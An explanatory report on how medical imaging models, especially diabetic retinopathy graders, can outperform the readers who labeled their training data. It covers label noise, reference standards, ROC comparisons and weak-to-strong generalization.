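# Medical imaging models that outperform the people who labeled their training data

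## Labels, readers and reference standards

A medical imaging model is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a finding or a grade of disease. Developers usually build one by collecting images, labeling each with a person's answer, and adjusting the program until its answers match the labels. The doctors and technicians who interpret such images, called readers in this report, often disagree with each other, so some of the labels must be wrong. Some models have still scored higher than the people whose labels they learned from.

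Doctors can disagree when they grade the same retinal photograph for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph that received widely varying grades, although doctors who later discussed the case agreed that it showed no retinopathy. For more than 20% of the images in that dataset, some doctors gave a grade of moderate or worse, which calls for referral to a specialist, while others gave a lower grade. Doctors disagree most about borderline cases. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, an optometrist, a general ophthalmologist and a retina specialist agreed 88% of the time that an eye had no retinopathy, but only 66% of the time on whether the patient needed an early, nonroutine follow-up.

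A developer who trains a model on such grades is training it on some wrong answers. To show that the model is still more accurate than the three doctors, the developer needs a reference standard more accurate than their grades, and has to score the doctors and the model in the same way.

### How a model learns, and from whom

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google trained a retinal model. The model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. For each photograph, it outputs its confidence in each of five grades, from no retinopathy to the most advanced form. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the confidence in the labeled grade. It repeats this over more than 1.6 million photographs, without checking whether the labels are right.

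The labelers in that project were graders at EyePACS, a retinal screening network, along with ophthalmologists and trainees in their last year of residency. The EyePACS graders gave each eye a single grade based on three photographs, and the Google team then attached that grade to each photograph. A photograph could therefore have a grade based on signs that were visible only in another photograph of the same eye.

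Other projects use the majority vote of several readers, findings that software extracts from written radiology reports, or the answers of paid or volunteer crowds. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a review of 60 papers, also found labels generated by another model. It put the variability within and between expert readers at 5% to 40%, depending on the specialty and the dataset. Labels can also come from outside the image, such as from a biopsy result or the patient's later course.

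### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Researchers score a reader or a model against a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. Machine learning researchers usually call it "ground truth" (Mermel, 2021, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*).

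The table below uses the numbers from a worked example in PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening software* (2016), intended for graders in England's eye screening program. A reader grades 100 images, and the program's final grade is the reference standard.

| | Reference: refer | Reference: do not refer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: refer | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Reader: do not refer | 0 | 60 | 60 |
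| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, here 20 of 20, or 100%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy, here 60 of 80, or 75%.

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. In a set of 100 images, the reference standard marks 20 for referral, a reader refers 40, and the two agree on 80 images. If the reader had chosen those 40 at random, they would agree with the reference on about 8 referrals and 48 non-referrals, or 56 images in all. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (80 − 56) / (100 − 56), or about 0.55. For scales with several grades, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the number of grades between the two ratings, so a four-grade error counts sixteen times as much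 as a one-grade error.

PHE Screening warns against ever reporting kappa without its table, since a model and a human reader can have the same kappa but make very different errors. On the test photographs, Krause and colleagues found a kappa of 0.84 for both the retinal model and one of the ophthalmologists. The model missed 6 of the 210 images with moderate or worse disease and raised 123 false alarms, while the ophthalmologist missed about 52 and raised about 14 false alarms.

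### A reader is a point and a model is a curve

Neither of those two is plainly better, because one misses less disease and the other raises fewer false alarms. An ophthalmologist who says yes or no has one sensitivity and one specificity, which is a single point on a graph of the two. The model returns a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Each threshold gives one operating point, and together these points trace a curve. The area under the curve of sensitivity against false-alarm rate, called the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

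The choice of threshold can change whether a model appears to outperform human readers. A figure from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) plots a commercial mammography program's curve among 552 dots, one for each human reader. At its developer's threshold, the program had 84% sensitivity and 89% specificity, while the readers averaged 90% and 76%, according to AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*. Only the difference in specificity was statistically significant. At a lower threshold, the program matches the readers' sensitivity on the same images.

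A fair comparison fixes either sensitivity or specificity and compares the other. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo* describes another mammography study, in which three programs were set to the specificity of the radiologists who had read the images first, about 96.6%. The radiologists had found 77.4% of the cancers. One program found 81.9%, and the other two each found about 67%.

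Many papers compare the model's curve with the average of the readers instead, which biases the comparison in the model's favor. If one reader has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and another has the two figures reversed, their average is 82.5% on both. A typical curve through both readers' points bends outward and passes above that average, so a model only as good as the two readers seems to beat the average reader. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a systematic review in which at least 70% of the papers comparing people with models used this kind of average. They redid several famous comparisons by fitting one curve to all the readers. In a study of skin cancer, the average of 22 dermatologists had fallen below the model's curve, but the dermatologists' fitted curve had an AUC of 0.97, against 0.94 for the model. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the points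 off published figures, so the numbers are approximate, but the direction of the bias follows from the shape of the curve. Their method also accounts for the number of readers in the margin of error, which matters when a study has only four.

*Human Versus Machine* (2021) rates matching on sensitivity or specificity as the best of the common methods, but notes that researchers still have to choose the point at which to match. The right point depends on how common the disease is and how serious each kind of error is. In the paper's worked example, a model is the best choice for screening a whole population, but one particular specialist is best in the follow-up clinic, where more patients are ill and a false alarm is more serious.

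### What "surpasses its labelers" can mean

In the loosest sense, a model outperforms its labelers if it beats a typical individual labeler. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) traces this result to psychology, where Goldberg found in 1970 that a simple model built to mimic experts' predictions could outperform the experts on new cases. A labeler's random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, so the model need not repeat them.

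Beating the combined labels a model learned from is usually harder than beating the individual labelers. When each image has one label from one reader, the labels are exactly as accurate as the average labeler, weighted by the number of images each graded, so a model that beats one also beats the other. This is no longer true when a developer combines several readers' labels for each image. On the test photographs of Krause and colleagues, three ophthalmologists working alone had sensitivities of 75% to 76%, while their majority vote reached 84% with similar specificity. At that specificity, a model with 80% sensitivity would be more accurate than each ophthalmologist but less accurate than their majority vote.

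The claim may instead be that the model beats experts more skilled than its labelers. For example, it might learn from trainees and general ophthalmologists and then outscore retina specialists. This is often the most impressive version of the claim, but the model may still not have beaten its combined labels. The ophthalmologists' majority vote had a kappa of 0.87 with the reference, higher than the individual scores of two of the three retina specialists (0.80 and 0.82). A model trained on such votes that scored 0.85 would beat those two specialists but still be less accurate than its training labels.

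In research on language models, weak-to-strong generalization means that a more capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI coined the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) for experiments in which a small model stood in for a human supervisor. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between that supervisor and GPT-4 trained on correct answers. They attribute this to knowledge the student already has from earlier training, which the weak labels only need to draw out. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that student and supervisor each have knowledge the other lacks, which could explain how a student with 60% accuracy learns from a supervisor with 70% and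 reaches 75%. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) gives proofs for simplified networks. Burns and colleagues caution that a student may avoid copying a small model's mistakes more easily than human ones. Results from medical imaging bear directly on that caution because the supervisors are human.

### Which tests bear on the claim

In principle, the labelers' own grades are enough to show that a model beats its labelers. Xu and colleagues start from the fact that two labelers agree at least as often as both are right. If one being right never makes the other less likely to be right, both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. So in a large pool, the labelers' average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement between pairs. If pairs agree on 64% of images on average, the average labeler is right on at most 80%. The proof uses the model's agreement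 with the majority vote as a lower bound on its accuracy, so a model that matches the vote on 85% of images would beat the average labeler.

The proof of that minimum assumes that where the vote is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With only two possible answers, the model must be right on more than half of the images that the vote gets wrong. A model trained on those same votes may well have learned their mistakes, in which case the proof does not apply.

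Most studies therefore use a separate reference standard, drawn either from additional readers of the same images or from an outcome (a biopsy, later follow-up or another test). Training labels can also come from either source. Report-derived labels and crowd votes count as readers' labels here because they come from people reading the images.

| | Reference from readers | Reference from outcomes |
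|---|---|---|
| Training labels from readers | Tests the claim, but a mistake that the reference panel shares with the labelers counts as a correct answer. The retinal model of Krause and colleagues belongs here. | Tests the claim most strictly. Shared mistakes count against model and readers alike. |
| Training labels from outcomes | Does not test the claim. A model that finds disease the panel missed loses points for it. | Can show that a model beats readers, but the model did not learn from their labels. |

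Only the top row tests whether a model can surpass its labelers. A model that outperforms radiologists after training on biopsy results learned from more accurate labels than radiologists could have provided by reading the images.

Within the top row, much depends on how independent the reference is. The FDA guidance requires a reference standard set without using the result of the test being evaluated, and warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. Practice is looser. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of Thailand's national screening program, some images never went to the specialists who settled disagreements. If the model and the local grader agreed on the severity of one of these images, their shared grade became the reference, so neither could be marked wrong on it. The three retina specialists whom Krause and colleagues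 scored had helped set the reference, which if anything favors the specialists. Readers still set references in current work. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study in Liberia, two optometrists graded the photographs and a senior retina ophthalmologist settled their disagreements.

Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, measured how scores change when an expert panel serves as the reference standard. Ten radiologists looked for cancer in chest X-rays from 50 patients with pathologically confirmed lung cancer and 50 people with normal CT scans. Their sensitivity was 66.4% when measured against pathology, but 83.8% when measured against the majority vote of seven other experts. The panel had missed about a third of the cancers. Those cases were counted as healthy,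 which removed them from the sensitivity calculation and turned correct detections into false positives. As a result, the expert-made references underestimated the specificity of a commercial detection program by 10 to 18 points, depending on which of five references the researchers used, and that of the radiologists by 5 to 10 points. Scoring against a panel can therefore hide a model's real advantage as well as create the appearance of one that doesn't exist.

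A program's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on the reference standard. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed programs that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers' consensus on the same images, but 47.9% against CT scans that were read blind. In 34 of the 44 studies they found, the label was a reading of the same image or had no traceable source. CT also misses some lesions. In a study of human cadavers, it found 89% of the lesions confirmed by tissue samples, while an ordinary dental X-ray found 27%.

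## Why a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues at Google (2017) tested whether a model can be more accurate than its training labels. They used images of handwritten digits, where the right answers are certain and they could choose how many labels to make wrong.

Researchers trained a simple neural network on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images that each show one digit from 0 to 9. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of 10,000 test images. The researchers then changed about half of the training labels, chosen at random, to a different digit. A network trained on those labels misread only 2.29% of the test images. With 80% of the labels wrong, the test error was 8.23%, so the network was still far more accurate than the labels it learned from.

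The team corrupted the labels once, before training began, so each mislabeled image kept the same wrong label throughout. The errors could therefore cancel out only across different images of the same digit. The 50,000 training images include about 5,000 sevens. When 80% of the labels are wrong, about 1,000 of those sevens still have the label 7, while each of the nine wrong digits appears on about 440 of them. Among images that look like a seven, 7 is still more than twice as common as any other label. At 90% wrong, all ten labels would be equally common, and the network could learn nothing from them. Guan and colleagues did see the error rise sharply once the labels became extremely unreliable.

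The comparison slightly favors the noisy labels, because the team tuned its training settings for the 80% case. Settings tuned for correct labels would have lowered the 1.01% error rate.

### What a wrong label is worth

Guan and colleagues also estimated how many noisy labels are worth one correct label. They used mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true answer. The unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. With ten equally likely digits, a correct label removes all the uncertainty, which is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. A label that is right 20% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine digits, removes very little:

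ln 10 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln(0.8/9) ≈ 0.044 nats

One correct label therefore carries as much information as about 52 of these noisy ones, so 60,000 noisy labels should carry as much as 60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3, or about 1,150, correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave a similar test error, so the network used most of the information in the noisy labels.

The same formula explains why making half the labels wrong did so little damage. A label that is right half the time carries about 0.51 nats of information, so four or five of them carry as much as one correct label. The network's 50,000 labels, half of them wrong, carried as much information as about 11,000 correct ones, which is plenty for learning to read digits.

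This tradeoff between the number of labels and their accuracy assumes that errors are random, but doctors' errors often aren't. It therefore may not justify buying several trainees' grades instead of one specialist's grade for the same money.

### Errors that wash out and errors that stay

A model trained on labeled images learns to estimate how probable each label is, given the image. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 retinal photographs apart, and readers have labeled 70 of them diseased and 30 healthy. The usual training penalty is lowest when the model gives each photograph a 70% chance of being labeled diseased. If it then reports the most probable label, it calls all 100 diseased. If all 100 eyes are diseased, the model is right about the 30 that the readers got wrong.

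The result changes if the 30 photographs have something visible in common, such as lesions so faint that readers usually overlook them. A model that can detect the faintness can separate those photographs from the rest, so it will learn to label similar photographs "healthy" and repeat the readers' mistake.

Researchers classify label errors, or noise, by what the chance of an error depends on. With class-dependent noise, it depends only on the true answer. For example, readers might miss 30% of diseased eyes, with every diseased eye equally likely to be missed, and wrongly flag 5% of healthy ones. With image-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the image, so readers might be more likely to miss faint disease than obvious disease. The digit experiment used the mildest kind of class-dependent noise, with the same error rate for every digit.

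Even severe class-dependent noise can leave a model's ranking of images intact. Suppose readers miss 60% of diseased eyes and flag 5% of healthy ones. A well-trained model gives an unmistakably diseased eye a 40% chance of the label "diseased", and an unmistakably healthy eye a 5% chance. For less clear cases, the model's score is 0.05 + 0.35 × the true chance of disease, so it rises as disease becomes more likely. With a threshold of 50%, this model would never report disease and would be worse than the readers, but a threshold of 20% would perfectly separate the unmistakably diseased eyes from the unmistakably healthy ones. The model's AUC would be as high as if the labels had been correct, but the developer would need some cases with reliable answers to find the right threshold.

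Readers' errors depend mostly on the image, since doctors disagree most about borderline cases, but a model can still surpass them. If readers label a certain kind of borderline image correctly 60% of the time, the most common label for that kind is still correct, so the model can learn the right answer. Errors persist when the model can distinguish a kind of image that readers mislabel more often than not.

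### Three readers and the images that fool everyone

A majority vote also corrects random errors better than shared ones. Suppose three readers each get 20% of images wrong on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The vote is wrong when exactly two of them err, which happens on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of images, or when all three err, which happens on 0.2³ = 0.8%. The vote's total error rate is 10.4%, about half that of a single reader.

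Now suppose 5% of images fool every reader, and the readers err independently, as before, on the other 95%. The majority vote is then wrong on 5% + 0.95 × 10.4%, or 14.9%, of images. Adding readers reduces only the errors on the 95% of images where they err independently.

| Readers voting | Vote wrong, independent errors only | Vote wrong, 5% of images fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
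| 3 | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 5% |

With only one label per image, a model can still get much of the benefit of a vote among many readers, because it pools the labels of images that look alike. In the right-hand column, each training label has a 24% chance of being wrong. With enough data, a model trained on those labels could reduce its error to 5%, well below the 14.9% error of three of its labelers voting on the test images.

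Whether it stays at 5% depends on what the model can distinguish. If the model can't distinguish the diseased images that every reader mislabels from ordinary diseased images, which readers usually label correctly, it will correctly label the mislabeled images as diseased.

Agreement between readers is a poor guide to how much of their error is shared. If their errors are all independent, two of these readers give the same answer on 68% of images (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). If there are also 5% of images that every reader misreads, agreement rises slightly to 69.6%, even though each reader is less accurate.

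### Students of weaker models

The weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues dealt with the harder kind of error, because a small language model's mistakes depend on the question. On language tasks, the students, which were large models trained on a small model's labels, typically recovered about half of the gap between their supervisor and a large model trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, and when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they were also copying mistakes. On the preference task, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose at first and then fell before they had gone through the training data once.

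Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student model that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly. More data therefore brings the student closer to the truth when the labeling errors are random, but closer to the supervisor when the errors follow from the input and the student can reproduce them.

More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. The team also added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when they contradict the label. For the largest student and smallest supervisor, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or made results worse, when the two models were close in size.

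Later theory explains part of this. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student that predicts a number by combining features it already has. Training chooses the combination with the smallest average squared difference from the supervisor's labels. They call the difference that remains the misfit, and they proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

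where both errors are average squared differences from the truth. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the student's predictions still differ from the labels by 4, the student's error is at most 6. The proof assumes that the student could have represented the truth exactly. Whatever it fails to fit in the labels must then be error.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The student's possible predictions form a set that contains the truth, and training picks the point in that set closest to the labels. The set must be convex, meaning that any blend of two predictors in the set is also in the set. Lines from the chosen point to the labels and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, which gives the inequality. If the student can use any linear combination of its features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. Charikar and colleagues show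 that a similar bound holds, with extra error terms, when the student can only approximate the truth and the data are finite. A student flexible enough to reproduce every label has no misfit, so the bound guarantees no gain.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) remove the assumptions that the set is convex and contains the truth. In their analysis, a student surpasses its supervisor when its predictions come close to the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. This resembles the vote of many readers, since averaging removes what varies between supervisors and keeps what they share.

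*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in one family of simple models, a student's error can fall faster with more data than its supervisor's. This cannot happen if the supervisor was already optimally tuned, which suggests that the student is removing errors that better training of the supervisor would have avoided. The student's advantage can also depend on when training stops. In the simplified networks of *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a student with plenty of data reached almost zero test error while its predictions still differed from some of its labels, but its error rose back to about the supervisor's level when training continued until it fit every label.

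### What disagreement cannot reveal

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows why disagreements among imperfect labelers may not reveal which one a developer should trust. It splits each labeler's error into a part that the model can represent, which the model inherits, and a part that it cannot represent, which it filters out. The most accurate labeler is therefore not always the best one to learn from. In one example, the labelers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the model's error is 3 when it cannot represent their largest error and 6 when it can.

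Disagreement between supervisors doesn't measure the errors they share. Each supervisor's answer is the truth plus an error, so subtracting one answer from another cancels both the truth and any error common to both answers.

Li and Cai turn this into an example with two possible worlds. Each case has three independent features, each equal to +1 or −1, and the student can use only the first two. Supervisor A always answers 2 × first + second + third. Supervisor B answers −2 × first + second − third. In World 1 the truth is half the first feature plus the third, and in World 2 it is the negative of that. The average squared errors are:

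| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on A | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor B | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on B | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Training on A's labels produces a student less accurate than A in World 1 and more accurate than A in World 2, yet both supervisors and both students give exactly the same answers in the two worlds. Even with unlimited cases and all of those answers, no one could guess better than chance whether the student had surpassed A. A developer with a million X-rays read by two radiologists could be in the same position if the diagnoses were never confirmed.

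Choosing well among supervisors requires correct answers for some of the cases. The number of answers needed grows at most with the number of supervisors and does not depend on how complex the student is, so a fairly small set of biopsy-confirmed cases might help a lot. That estimate comes from a theory of linear students trained with squared error, and Li and Cai tested it only on synthetic data. The cancellation of shared errors does not depend on either assumption.

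### Labels from a vision-language model

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) measured the effect of such errors on real medical images. The main labeler was BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on 15 million captioned figures to match biomedical images with text. It can label an image by choosing the closer of two descriptions, such as "malignant" and "benign", without training on that task. The researchers trained students on its labels and varying numbers of expert labels.

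One of their three benchmarks was PatchCamelyon, a set of lymph-node tissue images, half of which contain breast cancer. BiomedCLIP mislabeled 27.2% of the images and had an AUC of about 0.84. The researchers trained six student models, ranging from 8 million to 89 million parameters, on BiomedCLIP's labels and up to 50 expert labels. The students' best AUCs were all between 0.841 and 0.865, so they improved only slightly on BiomedCLIP, and size made little difference.

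The researchers also took the correct labels for the tissue images and flipped 27.2% of them at random, which kept the error rate the same and changed only the pattern of errors. Students trained on those labels reached AUCs of 0.938 to 0.958. This helps reconcile the previous result with the digit experiment, where labels that were 80% wrong produced an accurate network.

Students trained only on expert labels reached an AUC of 0.832 with 50 labels, 0.868 with 100, 0.936 with 1,000 and 0.970 with 5,000. Training on 50,000 labels with random errors was as effective as training on between 1,000 and 5,000 expert labels, while training on 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP was less effective than training on 100 expert labels. The study shows a limit of the digit result but does not contradict it, because Guan and colleagues claimed only that random errors need not hold a network back.

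BiomedCLIP's labels could also do harm. Adding 1,000 of them to 5,000 expert labels lowered the AUC from 0.970 to 0.954, and adding 50,000 lowered it to 0.874. Xu, James and Ryu propose using a program's labels only as long as a student trained on expert labels alone scores below one trained mostly on the program's labels. On the other two benchmarks, skin lesions and chest X-rays, this rule correctly predicted whether the extra labels would help in 39 of 42 comparisons. Training methods designed for noisy labels reduced the harm on skin lesions but did not eliminate it. With 1,000 expert labels, the best of these methods reached an AUC of 0.755, against 0.854 for a student trained without BiomedCLIP's labels.

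On chest X-rays, random errors did more harm than BiomedCLIP's errors. Many of the findings in that dataset are rare. Only 0.2% of the X-rays show a hernia, which would be about 10 in 5,000. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random would leave about 7 of those 10 labeled correctly, along with about 1,400 X-rays wrongly labeled as showing a hernia. In principle those errors would still cancel out with enough images, but 5,000 were far too few. BiomedCLIP detected only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, which is a crude but useful signal for most lung diseases.

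The researchers copied that one abnormality score to all 15 labels in the dataset, including "no finding", where a high score should have counted against the label. Student models trained mostly on these labels had an AUC of 0.284 for "no finding", far worse than guessing, and 0.459 for hernia. When only 50 of the dataset's own labels were used, adding BiomedCLIP's labels raised the average AUC across the 15 labels by 0.091 but made "no finding" worse. That label covers more than half of the X-rays, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the worse performance on healthy patients. This failure came from how the researchers used the labeler, and using a separate question for each finding might have avoided it.

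A program like BiomedCLIP gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, but doctors sometimes don't. In the retinal data that Guan and colleagues used, a doctor who graded an image a second time gave the same grade only 70.7% of the time, and two different doctors agreed 55.4% of the time. The image is the same at both readings, so it can't explain why a doctor's grade changed, and training should average out some of these errors. Consistent differences between doctors can also partly cancel out when many doctors share the labeling, and a network with a separate output for each doctor can model those differences directly. Neither percentage measures how often all the doctors are wrong about the same image.

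## Diabetic retinopathy models tested against panels of retina specialists

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, often before the patient notices vision changes. Doctors can treat the damage if they catch it early. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, go blind within five years without treatment. Screening programs therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and a grader checks the photographs for damage.

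The earliest sign is usually a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in the wall of a capillary that looks like a red dot. Damaged vessels may also bleed into the retina or leak fatty fluid, which leaves yellow deposits called hard exudates. In the last stage, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed into the eye. The international grading scale has five steps:

| Grade | What the photograph shows | Usual follow-up |
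|---|---|---|
| None | No signs of retinopathy | Screening every year |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only | Screening every year |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, such as hemorrhages, but less than severe disease | Another examination in six months |
| Severe | Widespread hemorrhages, or marked changes in the veins or small vessels | Ophthalmologist within weeks to months |
| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding from them | Ophthalmologist within weeks to months |

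Researchers usually count moderate or worse disease as "referable" because it requires closer follow-up than a yearly photograph. The grade can depend on a single red dot, since a small hemorrhage looks much like a microaneurysm. If the photograph shows no other lesions, calling the dot a hemorrhage raises the grade from mild to moderate. Macular edema, a swelling of the central retina, also counts as referable. Graders infer it from hard exudates because an ordinary photograph does not show the swelling.

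### The 2016 model and its majority votes

Google's retinal work started with a model that Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained on 128,175 photographs and described in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016). A group of 54 U.S. ophthalmologists and final-year trainees gave each photograph three to seven independent grades, and the team used the majority decision.

The test reference was also a majority vote. The team invited the board-certified ophthalmologists who had been most consistent when grading the same image twice. Eight of them graded 9,963 photographs from EyePACS clinics, and seven graded 1,748 photographs from French hospitals. On the EyePACS photographs, the model had an AUC of 0.991 for referable disease. At one threshold it found 90.3% of the cases with 98.1% specificity, and at a lower threshold it found 97.5% with 93.4% specificity.

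Those scores measure how well the model reproduced the vote of eight ophthalmologists, who were unanimous on only 19.6% of the images they voted referable. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged that the model might do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would miss. They also called for a test against experts who had not helped to develop the model.

The researchers ran two experiments on how many grades each image needs. In the first, adding grades to each training image did not improve the model, which is expected if random errors cancel across similar images. In the second, they kept the trained model fixed and reduced the number of grades in the tuning set, a separate group of images that developers use to measure progress and choose settings. With one grade per image instead of an average of 4.5, the measured specificity at 97% sensitivity fell by 36%.

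A single grader wrongly marks some healthy eyes as diseased. To catch 97% of the eyes the grader marked as diseased, the model's threshold has to be low enough to include most of those healthy eyes and many others like them. In this project, extra readers helped far more with measuring the model than with training it.

### 1.67 million cheap labels and 3,737 careful ones

Krause and colleagues followed that advice. They trained on 1,665,151 photographs from 238,610 people, about 13 times as many photographs as before. Most of the labels probably came from EyePACS graders alone, since Google's ophthalmologists had assessed only about 250,000 of the photographs for macular edema. Copying the EyePACS grade for a whole eye onto each of its three photographs added some wrong labels, but it also let the model train on photographs of different parts of the retina, which made it less dependent on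 a perfectly centered image.

The model had separate outputs for predicting the EyePACS grade and the ophthalmologists' grade, if there was one. Both outputs used the same analysis of the image, so the model could learn what lesions look like from both sets of labels. If EyePACS graders were stricter or more lenient than the ophthalmologists, the model could learn that difference instead of averaging the two sets of grades. Guan and colleagues had already gone further by using a separate output for each doctor.

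For tuning, three retina specialists graded 3,737 photographs independently and then discussed every disagreement until they settled on one grade. The team used these grades to choose the image resolution, network design, learning rate and thresholds between grades, but did not fit the model's millions of parameters to them.

The model's performance therefore came partly from adjudicated grades that were better than those its labelers had given. The adjudicated images amounted to only 0.22% of the training set, so the model could not have learned much from them about what retinopathy looks like, but they could have greatly affected its thresholds.

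### What the model found and what the doctors found

The test set had 1,958 photographs from patients who were not in the training or tuning sets. Three retina specialists graded and adjudicated them in the same way, and three other ophthalmologists graded them independently. Of the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade, 210 showed moderate or worse retinopathy according to the adjudicated reference.

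| | Cases found, of 210 | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ophthalmologists | | | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 176 | 31 | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Single retina specialists | | | 74–82% | 99% |
| Majority of three retina specialists, before discussion | 185 | 10 | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Model | 204 | 123 | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The model found 28 more cases than the ophthalmologists' majority but raised 92 more false alarms, about three for each extra case. Compared with the retina specialists' majority, it raised about six additional false alarms for each extra case. This may be a good trade-off in screening, where a false alarm usually means an unnecessary appointment and a missed case may go without follow-up for a year. Of the model's 123 false alarms, 75 were eyes with mild retinopathy and 48 were eyes with none.

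The model and both majorities recognized every severe or proliferative case as at least moderate. The model's higher sensitivity came entirely from detecting more moderate cases, which were the least urgent and required another examination in six months.

### Why the paper claims parity

Krause and colleagues wrote that the model was "on par" with individual ophthalmologists and retina specialists. Its sensitivity was at least 15 points higher than any of theirs, but its specificity was lower. When the team plotted the model's whole curve against the six doctors' points, they judged the model and the doctors roughly equal for mild, moderate, severe and proliferative disease, so most of the difference in sensitivity came from the choice of threshold.

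On the full five-step scale, the model's kappa of 0.84 was no higher than that of the best ophthalmologist, and one retina specialist reached 0.91. The way the model chose a grade partly explains this. It first checked whether its confidence in proliferative disease passed a threshold, then did the same for severe, moderate and mild disease, and gave the first grade that passed. The team set these thresholds to reach high sensitivity, so doubtful images tended to get the higher grade. The model's grade was wrong by two or more steps on 56 images, and was too high on 53 of them. Kappa penalizes a grade that is too high as much as one that is too low.

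The comparison also favored the three retina specialists, because they had set the reference. They discussed only the images on which they disagreed, so any mistake all three made stayed in the reference. Some of the 48 false alarms on eyes graded "no retinopathy" could therefore be correct detections, but no one checked them with another test.

The ophthalmologists had a different disadvantage because they graded without the retina specialists' discussions. In those discussions, the specialists worked out boundaries between the grades that they considered more precise than those used in everyday practice, for example on whether an image with numerous hemorrhages was moderate or severe. Some of the ophthalmologists' "errors" may therefore only mean that they drew the boundaries elsewhere.

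The test also left out the EyePACS graders, who matter most to the claim that a model can surpass its labelers because they supplied most of the training labels. The three ophthalmologists can stand in for the better-qualified labelers. The model may well have been more accurate than the EyePACS graders, but Krause and colleagues did not have those graders grade the test photographs for comparison.

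### A better reference revealed a better model

Krause and colleagues scored three versions of the model on the same test images, using two references. One was the majority vote of the three retina specialists before they talked, and the other was the grade they settled on afterward. The AUCs for moderate or worse disease were:

| | Against the majority vote | Against the adjudicated grade |
|---|---|---|
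| Original 2016 model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| The same model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

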